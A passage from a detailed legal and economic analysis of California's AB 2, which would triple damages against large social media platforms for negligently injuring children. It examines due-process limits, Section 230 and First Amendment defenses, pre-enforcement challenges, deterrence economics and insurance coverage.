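The $5,000 branch is more open to challenge as excessive. The child in the earlier example with $8,000 in losses and 120 violations would receive $600,000, or 75 times those losses. That ratio is lower than in *Williams*, but the amount is much larger. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord had cut off a tenant's utilities, and a statute imposed a penalty of $100 a day, which came to $17,300 over 173 days. The California Supreme Court found this excessive, objecting that the penalty was mandatory and could grow without limit however minor the wrong. The $5,000 branch is also mandatory, but it is capped at $1 million.

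Federal judges have similar doubts about adding up many small sums. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a company owed $925 million for making 1,850,440 illegal robocalls, at $500 each. The federal appeals court for the western states accepted that $500 per call was constitutional but held that the total might not be, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider this. A company facing thousands of AB 2 judgments might make the same argument about the total of those judgments, but it would be harder to win because each child would have sued separately and proved a real injury.

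Meta's lawyers in New Mexico relied on a different limit, the ban on excessive fines in the state and federal constitutions. They asked Mathew to go no higher than $3.45 billion, Hendricks reported. That argument will not help a company much against a family suing under AB 2, because the child receives all the damages. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal ban does not cover damages in a private suit when the government neither brought the case nor shares in the money.

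If a judge found an award unconstitutional, AB 2 itself would probably remain in force, because the judge could reduce that one award and leave the formula in place for other cases. The awards most likely to be found unconstitutional are those where the child's losses are modest but the number of violations is very high. A judge uneasy about such an award can often avoid the constitutional question by counting fewer violations.

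## Can federal immunity or free-speech rights block claims?

Federal law can defeat a family's negligence claim, and AB 2 increases damages only if that claim succeeds. Section 230 blocks claims that treat a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and the First Amendment protects some of companies' choices about how to arrange those posts. Claims about features such as autoplay have survived both defenses in Los Angeles, but no appeals court has decided whether they should have. AB 2 itself is less open to challenge on these grounds because it only raises damages for claims that the law already allows.

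### Section 230 and its early reading

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a libel case, according to the California Legislature's Senate Judiciary Committee. In 1995, a New York judge treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a defamatory message an unknown user had posted on one of its boards. Prodigy had promoted itself as family oriented and exercised editorial control over the boards. Traditionally, a publisher is liable for a libel as if it had written the words, while a distributor such as a bookstore is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about them. A service that moderated nothing might have counted as a distributor, so the ruling penalized Prodigy for moderating its boards.

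Under the 1996 law, no online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. The law also overrides inconsistent state laws, so California could not make an exception for injured children.

Courts soon applied Section 230 far beyond libel. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Ken Zeran's home phone number. Zeran received death threats. He called AOL repeatedly, and its staff promised to remove the messages, but new ones kept appearing. He sued AOL, alleging that it had responded negligently. The federal appeals court for several southeastern states held that Section 230 barred the suit because deciding whether to publish or remove a message is part of a publisher's role.

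Zeran's claim was much like one under Section 1714, because he had warned the company about a danger and accused it of carelessness. The California Supreme Court found some consequences of *Zeran*'s broad reading troubling but adopted it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), so state judges cannot simply disregard *Zeran*.

### Publishing users' posts or the company's own conduct?

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, now focuses on the duty that a company allegedly breached. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty arises from the company's role as a publisher of other people's material, but the claim can continue if the duty arises from something else the company does. One sign that a duty concerns publishing is that the company could fulfill it only by monitoring what users post.

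*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) shows how a negligence claim can pass this test. Two men used a networking website to lure a woman to a fake audition and raped her. She alleged that the site's owner already knew about the men from an outside source and had not warned her. The owner could have given a warning without removing or editing anything on the site, so the Ninth Circuit let her sue.

The court applied similar reasoning to Snapchat's speed filter in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the case about the crash at 113 miles an hour. The parents based their claim on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product, which the court distinguished from a publisher's duties. Snap could have removed the filter without reviewing users' messages. It had also made the filter itself, so the danger did not come from information provided by another person. But the court added that the parents could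 not have blamed Snap for publishing other users' videos of speeding.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's recommendation algorithm had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson another user's video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation, because it was TikTok's own expression.

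The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2 wrongly attributes *Anderson* to the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial judges in California. *Anderson* is a Third Circuit decision, so it binds no court in the state. The Ninth Circuit has reached roughly the opposite conclusion about recommendations.

Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind California's state courts either. State judges usually give them considerable weight on questions of federal law, and Judge Kuhl relied on *Lemmon* in the Los Angeles coordinated cases. But a state judge who found *Anderson* more convincing could follow it, as long as the result was compatible with *Barrett*.

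### Recent decisions for and against platforms

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) is probably the most useful recent precedent for companies. Members of the Rohingya minority who had fled attacks in Myanmar sued Meta for at least $150 billion on claims including negligence and defective design. They alleged that Facebook's design spread incitement against them because its algorithm amplified hateful posts that users reacted to, and likes and comments rewarded people for writing more.

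The court affirmed the dismissal. Although the claim was framed as one for product design, the court held that these complaints were about Facebook's "core design as a publishing platform". It also held that matching users with posts is publishing even when the users have not asked for them.

All three judges were nonetheless unhappy with the precedents they had to follow. Judges Marsha Berzon and William Fletcher urged a larger panel of the court to reconsider whether Section 230 should protect recommendations. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, wrote separately that the court had strayed from the statute's original meaning. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), lawyers who analyzed the decision, said it showed "a doctrine in flux".

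Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objected that the judges had raised the issue unnecessarily. The trial judge had dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs filed it too late, and the appeals court could have decided the case on that ground alone. The three judges' doubts do not change the law. Until a larger panel or the U.S. Supreme Court does, a family in federal court in California has to assume that Section 230 protects recommendations.

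Other recent decisions have depended on the details of the claim. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims of a plaintiff who said that a dating app had matched him, at 15, with adults who raped him. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the court let the family of a teenager who killed himself after anonymous harassment sue an app over its broken promise to unmask bullies, but not over its decision to offer anonymous messages.

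*Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025) was better for plaintiffs. Two boys said that Twitter had made it too difficult to report sexual images of them. The court allowed that claim because a company can build a working reporting system without having a duty to monitor posts, even if a report later leads it to remove a post.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit also made Section 230 less useful for avoiding trial. Before trial, Meta had appealed some of Judge Gonzalez Rogers's rulings in the federal coordinated cases, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to face the suits at all. The court dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, which a company can raise on appeal after a final judgment, like most other defenses. When Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, it says so explicitly, as it did in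 a statute protecting certain charities from antitrust suits.

The court did not decide whether Section 230 bars any of the families' claims. But a defendant in federal court may now have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers that question. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services without Meta's resources would have to pay to defend suits they should eventually win, and would remove users' speech to avoid being sued. Services below AB 2's $100 million threshold are exempt from its extra damages but can still be sued.

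In state court, a company that loses a Section 230 argument before trial can ask the Court of Appeal to review the ruling early, but the court usually declines. A company that has to wait risks triple damages at trial under AB 2 while the main legal question remains open, which should make it more willing to settle.

### The rulings in Los Angeles and Oakland

Kuhl rejected the Section 230 defense in 2023, in 2025 and again after the K.G.M. verdict. She gave much the same reason each time: if features harm children regardless of which posts they see, the claims do not depend on the companies' role as publishers. In June 2026 she also noted that she had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

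Gonzalez Rogers considered each feature separately, asking whether the company could fix it without changing how it publishes. Claims about parental controls and age verification passed this test, but those about recommendation algorithms and endless feeds did not.

She also excluded claims about the timing of notifications, because she concluded that Section 230 protected notifications about other users' posts and the First Amendment protected notifications of the companies' own content. She let the families argue that the companies should have warned users about dangerous features, but the Ninth Circuit noted that she expressed "skepticism" about that theory and said she might return to it.

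The same child's claim could therefore succeed in Los Angeles and fail in Oakland. If the 13-year-old girl from the earlier examples sued over notifications that woke her at night, Kuhl would probably let a jury hear the claim, while Gonzalez Rogers would probably dismiss most of it. Californian families usually sue the big platforms in state court, so Kuhl's approach matters more for AB 2 for now.

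The companies' best argument against Kuhl is that an endless feed can't addict anyone without content. The speed filter in *Lemmon* was dangerous even if the driver never looked at another user's post, but autoplay does nothing unless there is another video to play. Deciding how quickly to show the next item could be seen as part of publishing, just as a television channel decides how long to pause between programs.

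Families can answer that a company can turn off autoplay without examining, removing or demoting any video, and that users could still watch whatever they liked. That argument fits the monitoring test well. *Doe 1 v. Meta* makes it less secure, because the Rohingya plaintiffs also complained about tools, such as likes, that work the same way for every post. But their injuries came from what the posts said, while a child who loses sleep to autoplay may be just as tired whatever the videos show.

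### Which claims are likely to survive

Whether federal law blocks a claim depends on how the family describes the company's mistake. The estimates below cover Section 230 and, for claims about notifications, also the First Amendment.

| Claim | What the company should have done | Los Angeles coordinated cases | Federal court in California | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay and endless scroll | Wait for a tap, or add stopping points | Likely to survive | Doubtful | The features deliver other people's posts |
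| Night-time notifications | Stay silent overnight | Likely to survive | Doubtful | Many notifications announce other users' posts |
| Weak age checks | Take reasonable steps to learn a user's age | Likely to survive | Fairly likely to survive | *Grindr*, if the injury came from contact with an adult |
| Recommended content | Not show the child certain posts | Unlikely to survive | Very unlikely to survive | *Doe 1 v. Meta* |
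| Contact by strangers | Not connect the child with dangerous people | Mostly unlikely to survive | Mostly unlikely to survive | *Grindr* and earlier decisions on matching users |

The most useful exceptions to federal immunity apply to claims about strangers. A family could rely on *Internet Brands* if the company knew about a particular predator and gave no warning, or on *Doe 1 v. Twitter* if the company provided no workable way to report him. Either claim would be narrower than a claim that the platform was unsafe, but a jury that accepted it could still find the company negligent under Section 1714, which would trigger AB 2's damages.

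Many children will have been harmed by both a feature and the posts it delivered. If autoplay kept a girl awake and some of the videos encouraged her to starve herself, her lawyers would want to base her claim on the lost sleep. The jury would then have to exclude the harm caused by the videos' message from her damages. If it valued all her losses at $600,000 but attributed $200,000 to the content, she would receive three times $400,000 under AB 2, or $1.2 million instead of $1.8 million. Each dollar attributed to content would reduce the award by three dollars, so companies will have more reason to dispute what caused the harm.

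### What the K.G.M. appeal could decide

Section 230 is likely to be a central issue in the K.G.M. appeal. The companies raised it throughout the trial, according to ABC News. The case goes to the California Court of Appeal, whose published decisions bind trial judges statewide, so the decision could determine whether later families have claims that AB 2 can enhance.

If the court upholds the verdict and agrees with Kuhl about Section 230, families will be able to sue over autoplay, endless scroll and similar features without fighting over immunity each time. If it decides that Section 230 protects these features, families could use AB 2 mostly for claims about age checks, parental controls, filters and failures to warn, which seem to apply to fewer children's injuries.

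The court could also order a new trial if it decided that some features were fair grounds for liability but others were not. The verdict form had no question about which features jurors considered negligent, so the appeals court could not tell whether they had relied on a protected one. It might also order a new trial if it thought the jury heard too much about content despite Kuhl's instructions.

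The jury in K.G.M.'s case separately found that the companies failed to warn users. A company can issue a warning without changing any post, so this finding might support the award even if Section 230 protects the features themselves. The companies would reply that a duty to warn about publishing still burdens publishing, which is roughly what worried Gonzalez Rogers.

After Kuhl's June ruling, Matthew Bergman, who represents K.G.M., said in a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center that Section 230 was no longer a safe harbor for companies that deliberately design addictive products. That was premature, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Even a Court of Appeal decision may not be final, because the U.S. Supreme Court can review how a federal statute is interpreted. It has not yet decided this question. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it agreed to consider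 whether Section 230 protects recommendations but resolved the case on other grounds.

### Does liability for design burden editorial choice?

The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as bans on speech. The California Assembly's privacy committee cited *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Supreme Court set aside damages against protesters who picketed near a soldier's funeral. A company that loses a negligence suit can therefore argue that the verdict punishes it for speaking.

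Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech based on its content. The state must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Judges usually apply a less strict test, intermediate scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech regardless of its content. The law must then fit a significant interest reasonably closely, but it does not have to be the least restrictive method available.

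AB 2's opponents argued that it would impose liability for "the expressive choices social media platforms make in designing the user experience". They relied mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court said that a platform that compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards engages in expression, much as a newspaper editor does.

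Senate staff answered that the companies already owe a duty of ordinary care, that the duty is content-neutral, and that AB 2 adds no obligation to remove anything. They accepted that arranging posts can be expressive but denied that this excuses negligence. Their support for the last point was weak, because they cited *Anderson*, which was about Section 230, and an antitrust case about ski resorts.

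Older California cases show that free-speech rights can block a negligence claim even when it rests on a neutral duty. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable for negligence and rejected its free-speech defense. But in *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), the Court of Appeal rejected a negligence claim by a girl whose attackers had allegedly copied a scene from a television film. The broadcaster had not urged anyone to commit the crime, and liability would have deterred broadcasters from showing difficult subjects.

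The same general duty of care applied in both cases, but the radio station had created a dangerous contest, while the broadcaster had shown a film whose ideas somebody imitated. Night-time notifications and autoplay seem closer to the contest. A claim that a platform should not have shown a girl posts about dieting is closer to the film, and would probably fail even without Section 230.

Personalized feeds fall somewhere between these cases. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behavior by giving them what they seem to want. A feed that ranks videos solely by how long a child is likely to watch fits that description. Companies will reply that their feeds also reflect rules about what is acceptable or worth promoting, so a court would have to examine how each feed works.

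*Anderson* creates a problem for both sides. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, Section 230 does not protect it, but the First Amendment might. A family that uses *Anderson* to get around Section 230 therefore strengthens the company's free-speech argument. A company that claims Section 230 immunity because its feed is other people's speech will have some difficulty claiming First Amendment protection for the feed as its own speech. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since newspapers publish letters from readers and still exercise judgment in choosing them.

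### The ruling on California's addictive-feeds law

The Ninth Circuit had a chance to apply *Moody* in a challenge to California's SB 976. The 2024 law restricts personalized feeds, limits notifications to minors at night and during school hours, and requires protective default settings. The trade association NetChoice sued to block it, arguing in part that the feed restrictions interfere with editorial judgment, according to EPIC.

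In September 2025, the court ruled differently on different features, as an encyclopedia article on *NetChoice v. Bonta* summarizes:

- NetChoice lacked standing (the right to bring the claim) to challenge the restrictions on feeds on its members' behalf.
- A requirement to put minors' accounts in a private mode by default survived intermediate scrutiny.
- A requirement to hide like counts from minors by default had to meet strict scrutiny and failed.

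If a family won a verdict that a platform was negligent for showing a child how many likes her photograph received, the verdict would face an objection similar to the one in the ruling on like counts, because the number conveys information. A claim about autoplay avoids that particular problem.

The decision also left the companies free to bring their own challenges with evidence about their own algorithms. In November 2025, Google and Meta each sued over SB 976, again claiming a right to curate posts, according to PPC Land. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* reports that the attorney general's office pointed to the Ninth Circuit's view that the existing challenge to the feed restrictions was likely to fail. The Ninth Circuit's view is encouraging for families suing over feeds, but the court did not rule that feeds are never expression.

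### Extra damages for large platforms only

Opponents also argued that courts should review AB 2 more strictly because it singles out large social media platforms. Staff replied that Section 1714 applies to everybody, whoever is speaking and whatever they say. That is true, but the opponents were objecting to the extra damages, which only social media platforms with more than $100 million a year in revenue owe. If Netflix and TikTok both harmed a child through careless use of autoplay, only TikTok would owe three times the child's losses.

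The Supreme Court has sometimes distrusted laws that burden only part of the media. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers because smaller users were exempt. But in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), it applied only intermediate scrutiny to special rules for cable television because the rules reflected real differences between cable and other media.

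California would rely on *Turner*. AB 2 defines a platform by what its users can do there, without reference to any topic or opinion, and the Legislature found that children are uniquely vulnerable on such services. A company would answer that games and streaming services use many of the same features. A similar argument partly succeeded in the SB 976 case, where the trial judge blocked the limits on notifications early in the case. He observed that a sports website could still send a child the same alert that Facebook was barred from sending.

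The amount of damages can also matter. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states could make publishers compensate private people for negligent libel, but could not allow punitive damages unless the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The justices worried that large awards for carelessness would deter lawful speech. AB 2 likewise imposes damages beyond compensation for ordinary negligence. *Gertz* is the best answer to the staff's argument that a law that only increases damages cannot create a new First Amendment problem.

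*Gertz* probably threatens only some applications of AB 2. A larger award does not burden speech when a child is injured by conduct that is not speech, such as a broken parental control. If the First Amendment fully protects what the company did, the family cannot recover even ordinary damages. The extra damages therefore need their own justification mainly when a feature, perhaps a personalized feed, is partly expressive but a state may still require compensation for the harm. Intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test in those cases, and AB 2 has a reasonable chance of passing it because a company owes nothing unless a jury finds that it was careless and injured a child. Due process separately limits excessive awards.

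### Would the law force everyone to prove their age?

AB 2 applies even if a company does not know that a user is under 18. Opponents argued that this "amounts to a requirement to age verify all users", which would burden adults who want to read or post anonymously and teenagers, who also have free-speech rights. Senate staff answered only that the bill imposed no new liability.

The staff's answer is correct but incomplete. A negligent company was already liable even if it did not know a child's age. AB 2 increases what the company must pay, which gives it more financial reason to check ages, although the law does not require it to. The Digital Age Assurance Act weakens the objection further because it will require apps to request users' age brackets regardless of AB 2.

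The Constitution limits a state's power to require age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites. But that law targeted material that is legally obscene for minors, whereas minors have a right to see most of what is on social media. In its complaint against SB 976, NetChoice (2024) relied on that right and on the principle that a state may not obstruct adults' access to speech to protect children.

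The Ninth Circuit did not resolve this argument in the SB 976 case because it considered the challenge to age checks premature, although NetChoice (2025) had insisted that the issue was ready for decision. If it was too early to challenge a law that expressly requires companies to estimate users' ages, it would be even harder to challenge AB 2 in advance on the ground that it might indirectly encourage such checks.

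Opponents also argued that AB 2 could drive platforms to exclude teenagers altogether, violating teenagers' rights to speak and read. Staff described this as a claim that the Constitution entitles a platform to operate negligently. That was a little unfair, because even a careful company might exclude teenagers if it feared that juries would make mistakes. But a company choosing to exclude teenagers is different from the state ordering it to, and a court would want strong evidence that AB 2 had left platforms no practical choice.

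### Challenging AB 2 before anyone uses it

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued to block AB 2. Social media companies had instead sued over several related laws. Their November suits over AB 1709, the ban on addictive features, rely on both Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. In its complaint, Meta accused the state of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech", Lecher reported.

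NetChoice has also challenged AB 56, which requires health warnings. It argues that the state cannot force platforms to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. In October 2026, it filed an amended complaint against SB 976, according to NetChoice's page on the case.

Companies would find AB 2 harder to block in advance than AB 1709. The attorney general enforces AB 1709, so a company can ask a federal judge to bar him from enforcing it. No official enforces AB 2. The lawsuits will come from families whom nobody can yet identify, and an order against the attorney general would not stop them from suing. Abortion providers faced the same problem in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), when they challenged a Texas law that private people enforced through lawsuits. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue the state's judges,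 court clerks or attorney general to block the law in advance, although it let them proceed against some licensing officials.

A company also has to show that the law threatens it with a real and fairly immediate injury. AB 1709 forces companies to remove features or risk penalties from the day it takes effect, whereas AB 2 costs a company money only if a child sues, a jury finds negligence, and the award exceeds what the company would have owed without the law. A company that says it is already changing its product out of fear of such verdicts would come close to admitting that it expects juries to find its current product negligent.

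*Moody* also requires anyone who wants a court to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. AB 2 covers dangerous filters, broken safety tools and ignored warnings as well as feeds, and many of those applications burden little or no speech. A judge would find it hard to weigh these applications against each other before any family had brought a case.

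A company avoids these obstacles once a family sues it, because it can then raise the Constitution as a defense. In the first suits filed after 1 January 2027, it can ask the judge, before any verdict, to strike the request for enhanced damages and let the ordinary negligence claim continue. The judge may prefer to wait until a jury has decided whether the company was negligent, because if the jury finds it was not, the judge would not need to decide the constitutional question.

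## Will higher damages make platforms safer?

AB 2 will probably push the largest platforms to fix features that are cheap to change, such as night-time notifications, but it is unlikely on its own to make them rebuild their feeds. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so any forecast rests on economic theory and on how companies have responded to other lawsuits.

### Why supporters want higher damages

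Supporters argue that platforms take too little care because other people pay for the injuries. Suppose a feature earns a company $10 million a year and causes $15 million of harm, which falls on families, schools and public health services. The company profits by keeping the feature, even though society as a whole loses $5 million. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would remove the feature without being ordered to.

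Ordinary damages are already supposed to make platforms safer. *Support AB 2 (Lowenthal) Injuries to children* (2025), a letter from the advocacy group Tech Oversight California, argued that the losses plaintiffs could prove had been too small to deter some of the world's most profitable companies. But high profits don't by themselves justify higher damages, because a precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents is worth taking whether a company is rich or poor.

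A better reason is that many injured children never sue. In *California Assembly Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Hold Social Media Companies Accountable*, from Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's office, James Steyer of Common Sense Media compared platforms with bicycle makers. He pointed out that if a child's bike breaks and hurts her, her parents can already take the maker to court. Those parents can see the broken bike, but the parents of a depressed teenager may never connect her illness with an app's notifications, or may be unable to prove the connection.

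### When does tripling make a company pay the full cost?

*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award extra damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The extra money makes up for the cases in which the injurer pays nothing.

If the average harm to an injured child is *H* and a fraction *p* of injuries lead to payment, a company facing ordinary damages pays an average of *p* × *H* per injured child. To make it pay *H* on average, a court has to multiply the damages by 1/*p*. AB 2's multiple of three is therefore exactly right if one injury in three leads to payment.

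Suppose a carelessly designed feature injures 300 children, each of whom loses $100,000. The total harm is $30 million, and the company could prevent it for $20 million.

| Injuries that lead to payment | Multiple needed | Company pays with ordinary damages | Company pays with tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | $15 million | $45 million |
| 1 in 3 | 3 | $10 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
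| 1 in 100 | 100 | $300,000 | $900,000 |

Tripling damages makes prevention the cheaper choice in the first two rows, but in the last two the company still saves money by leaving the feature unchanged.

Nobody knows the real fraction, because nobody knows how many children platforms have negligently injured. The two coordinated groups of suits together held a little over 6,000 cases in November 2026, including some from school districts. There are roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17. If platforms had injured one in a hundred of them, fewer than 3 percent of the injured would have sued, and tripling damages would fall far short. If platforms had injured one in a thousand, about a quarter would have sued, which is much closer to the one-third at which tripling would be enough. In either case, *p* is lower than the share who sued, because not everyone who sues will be paid.

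The branch that awards $5,000 per violation could partly fill the gap. A child with $100,000 in losses who proved 200 violations would receive $1 million, ten times those losses. Children with modest losses are also the least likely to sue, so a high multiple makes the most sense for them. This gives courts some reason to count violations generously, although doing so would be excessive for a feature if most of the children it harmed sued.

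Delay weakens deterrence too. K.G.M. joined Instagram at 9 and won her verdict at 20. If a company can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a $9 million payment due in eleven years costs it about $3.9 million today. The executives who approved the feature may have left by the time it pays. Polinsky and Shavell also doubted that punitive awards against corporations punish the right people, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees at fault.

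AB 2's most unusual feature, extra damages without proof of malice, fits the theory well. Calandrillo (2012) argued that requiring reprehensible conduct had no economic justification, because a careless defendant who has escaped liability before is also paying too little. But this reasoning supports extra damages where injuries are easy to miss, and AB 2 triples every award. If a platform's error injures a child in an obvious way and the family would certainly have sued, tripling makes the company pay three times the harm.

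Overpayment of this kind matters less under a negligence rule than under strict liability. As long as juries can tell careful companies from careless ones, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, whatever the multiple.

### How large are the sums for a company like Meta?

Under AB 2, the losses the K.G.M. jury found would have led to an award of $9 million. Meta had revenue of $200.97 billion and income of $83.28 billion in 2025, according to the California Legislature. It therefore took in $9 million in revenue about every 24 minutes.

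One award would not worry a company of that size, but thousands might. AB 2 excludes the existing suits, so the table below assumes a new wave of them. It also assumes that 40 percent of claims succeed, that the rest recover nothing, and that tripling the damages always gives more than the $5,000 alternative. The totals are for all the companies combined.

| Claims | Average actual damages | Total with ordinary damages | Total under AB 2 |
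|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $500,000 | $80 million | $240 million |
| 3,000 | $500,000 | $600 million | $1.8 billion |
| 3,000 | $3 million | $3.6 billion | $10.8 billion |

California has about 12 percent of the country's population, so the first row is roughly what Californian children would file if they sued at the same rate as the individuals in one of the existing groups. The last row assumes that every successful plaintiff is as badly hurt as K.G.M., which is unlikely. Even the total in that row is about 5 percent of Meta's annual revenue, and several companies would share it over many years.

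State governments can threaten much larger sums because they do not have to prove an injury to each child. Before settling with the states, Meta calculated that it could face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, according to *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins* (Mekelburg, 2026). A lawyer for California put the figure closer to $193 billion and suggested that Meta had chosen the higher one for "shock value".

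When a company decides whether to change a particular feature, though, it should compare the damages with what that feature earns rather than with its total revenue. In the earlier example, muting overnight notifications for a million 13-year-olds cost the company $3 million a year in lost advertising. A single $9 million award would cancel out three years of that income, so the company should mute them. But if replacing personalized feeds reduced Meta's revenue by only 1 percent, it would lose about $2 billion a year, more than the total in the table's second row. For a company making that calculation, AB 2 would rarely be reason enough to change the feed.

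### More suits and larger settlements

Tripling damages makes smaller injuries worth suing over. Suppose a law firm expects to spend $600,000 on a case, takes a third of any award, and has a 40 percent chance of winning. With ordinary damages, it breaks even only if the child's losses are at least $4.5 million. Under AB 2, losses of $1.5 million are enough. If firms share experts and documents across many cases and cut the cost of each to $60,000, AB 2 lowers the break-even point from $450,000 to $150,000.

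The number of families who can find lawyers could matter as much as the damages multiple. If more families found lawyers and the share of injuries that led to payment rose from 5 percent to 10 percent, companies would pay for 30 percent of the harm under AB 2 instead of 15 percent. But some of the new suits would be weak, and companies might pay to settle those too.

Higher damages can make cases harder to settle. Suppose a child has $500,000 in losses, her family thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the company thinks the chance is 30 percent. With ordinary damages, the family values the claim at $250,000 and the company values it at $150,000. They would settle if a trial would cost them more than $100,000 together. Tripling the damages widens the difference to $300,000, so the cost of a moderately expensive trial might no longer be enough to make them settle.

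Social media trials cost far more than that, and companies have other reasons to avoid them. The chief executives of Meta and Snap were expected to testify in the second Los Angeles trial (Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*), but the companies settled first. All four companies had also settled the first school district case due for trial, in Kentucky (Reuters, 2026, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*). The companies settled these cases without facing AB 2's tripled damages, so the law will probably increase settlement amounts more than it changes how often companies settle.

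A confidential settlement can still deter the company that pays it. But other companies learn less from it than from a verdict, which can show them what features a jury considers careless, and AB 2 has no safety standard they could consult instead.

### Will insurers pay?

Insurance can weaken deterrence because a company has less reason to prevent injuries that its insurer will pay for. Insurers may counteract this by charging careless companies more. But Meta may have to pay for much of its own litigation.

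In February 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court ruled that Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it in the social media suits. He applied California law, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026). The policies covered accidents, and Rennie held that the intentional design and operation of a platform was not an accident. Reed Smith's *Insurance coverage fallout in the wake of social media addiction ruling* explains that the ruling extends to claims that families had pleaded as negligence.

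Families focus on design because claims about users' posts usually fail under Section 230. But Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, points out that this also helps insurers argue that the company acted deliberately. A family can consistently say that Meta chose to build autoplay and was careless about the danger, but under Rennie's reasoning, the deliberate choice is enough to mean the policy doesn't cover the claim.

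The ruling covers the cost of defending the suits, not the damages, according to Insurance Business' *Meta's insurers win child harm defense battle in Delaware court*. But an insurer's duty to defend is normally broader than its duty to pay damages, so a company that loses defense coverage will seldom get its damages paid. Malone and O'Neill (2026), whose law firm usually represents policyholders, called the decision potentially troubling for them in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). Google has won the right to litigate its own coverage in California, according to Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight*, so another judge may rule differently.

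California does not allow insurers to pay punitive damages. If courts treat the extra two-thirds of a tripled award under AB 2 as punitive, a company would have to pay that part itself, even if its policy covered the rest.

Meta can afford to go without insurance, but this would be harder for a platform with annual revenue just above AB 2's $100 million threshold. A single uninsured award of $9 million would take about 9 percent of that revenue. The law will therefore probably deter smaller covered platforms more than the large companies its supporters had in mind.

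### Could platforms become worse for teenagers?

Opponents predicted that companies would protect themselves by removing lawful posts, dropping useful features or excluding teenagers. Chamber of Progress told legislators that isolated young people had the most to lose. It cited a *Lancet* commission on self-harm, which found that social media may help protect people at risk who struggle to make friends in person.

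Supporters replied that AB 2 costs a company nothing unless a family proves in court that the company's negligence injured a child. That is true of the law's text, but in practice the law can also cost companies that weren't negligent, because companies settle many unproven claims and juries sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose a company has been careful, but 40 teenagers whose depression has other causes sue it. Juries wrongly blame the company in four of the 40 cases, and each of those four plaintiffs has $500,000 in losses. The company pays $2 million with ordinary damages and $6 million under AB 2. If teenage users bring in $4 million in profit over the same period, the company still makes money from them with ordinary damages but loses money under AB 2, which gives it a reason to shut them out. Nobody would be safer, and teenagers who relied on the app for support would be worse off.

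A small service with few teenage users is the most likely to exclude them. The biggest platforms earn much more from teenagers and also want them to remain users as adults. When Meta settled with the states, it limited teenagers' use instead of banning them, and it exempted direct messages so that they could stay in touch with friends and family. Those terms are some evidence against the prediction of mass exclusion, although the states helped write them and a company acting alone might impose broader restrictions.

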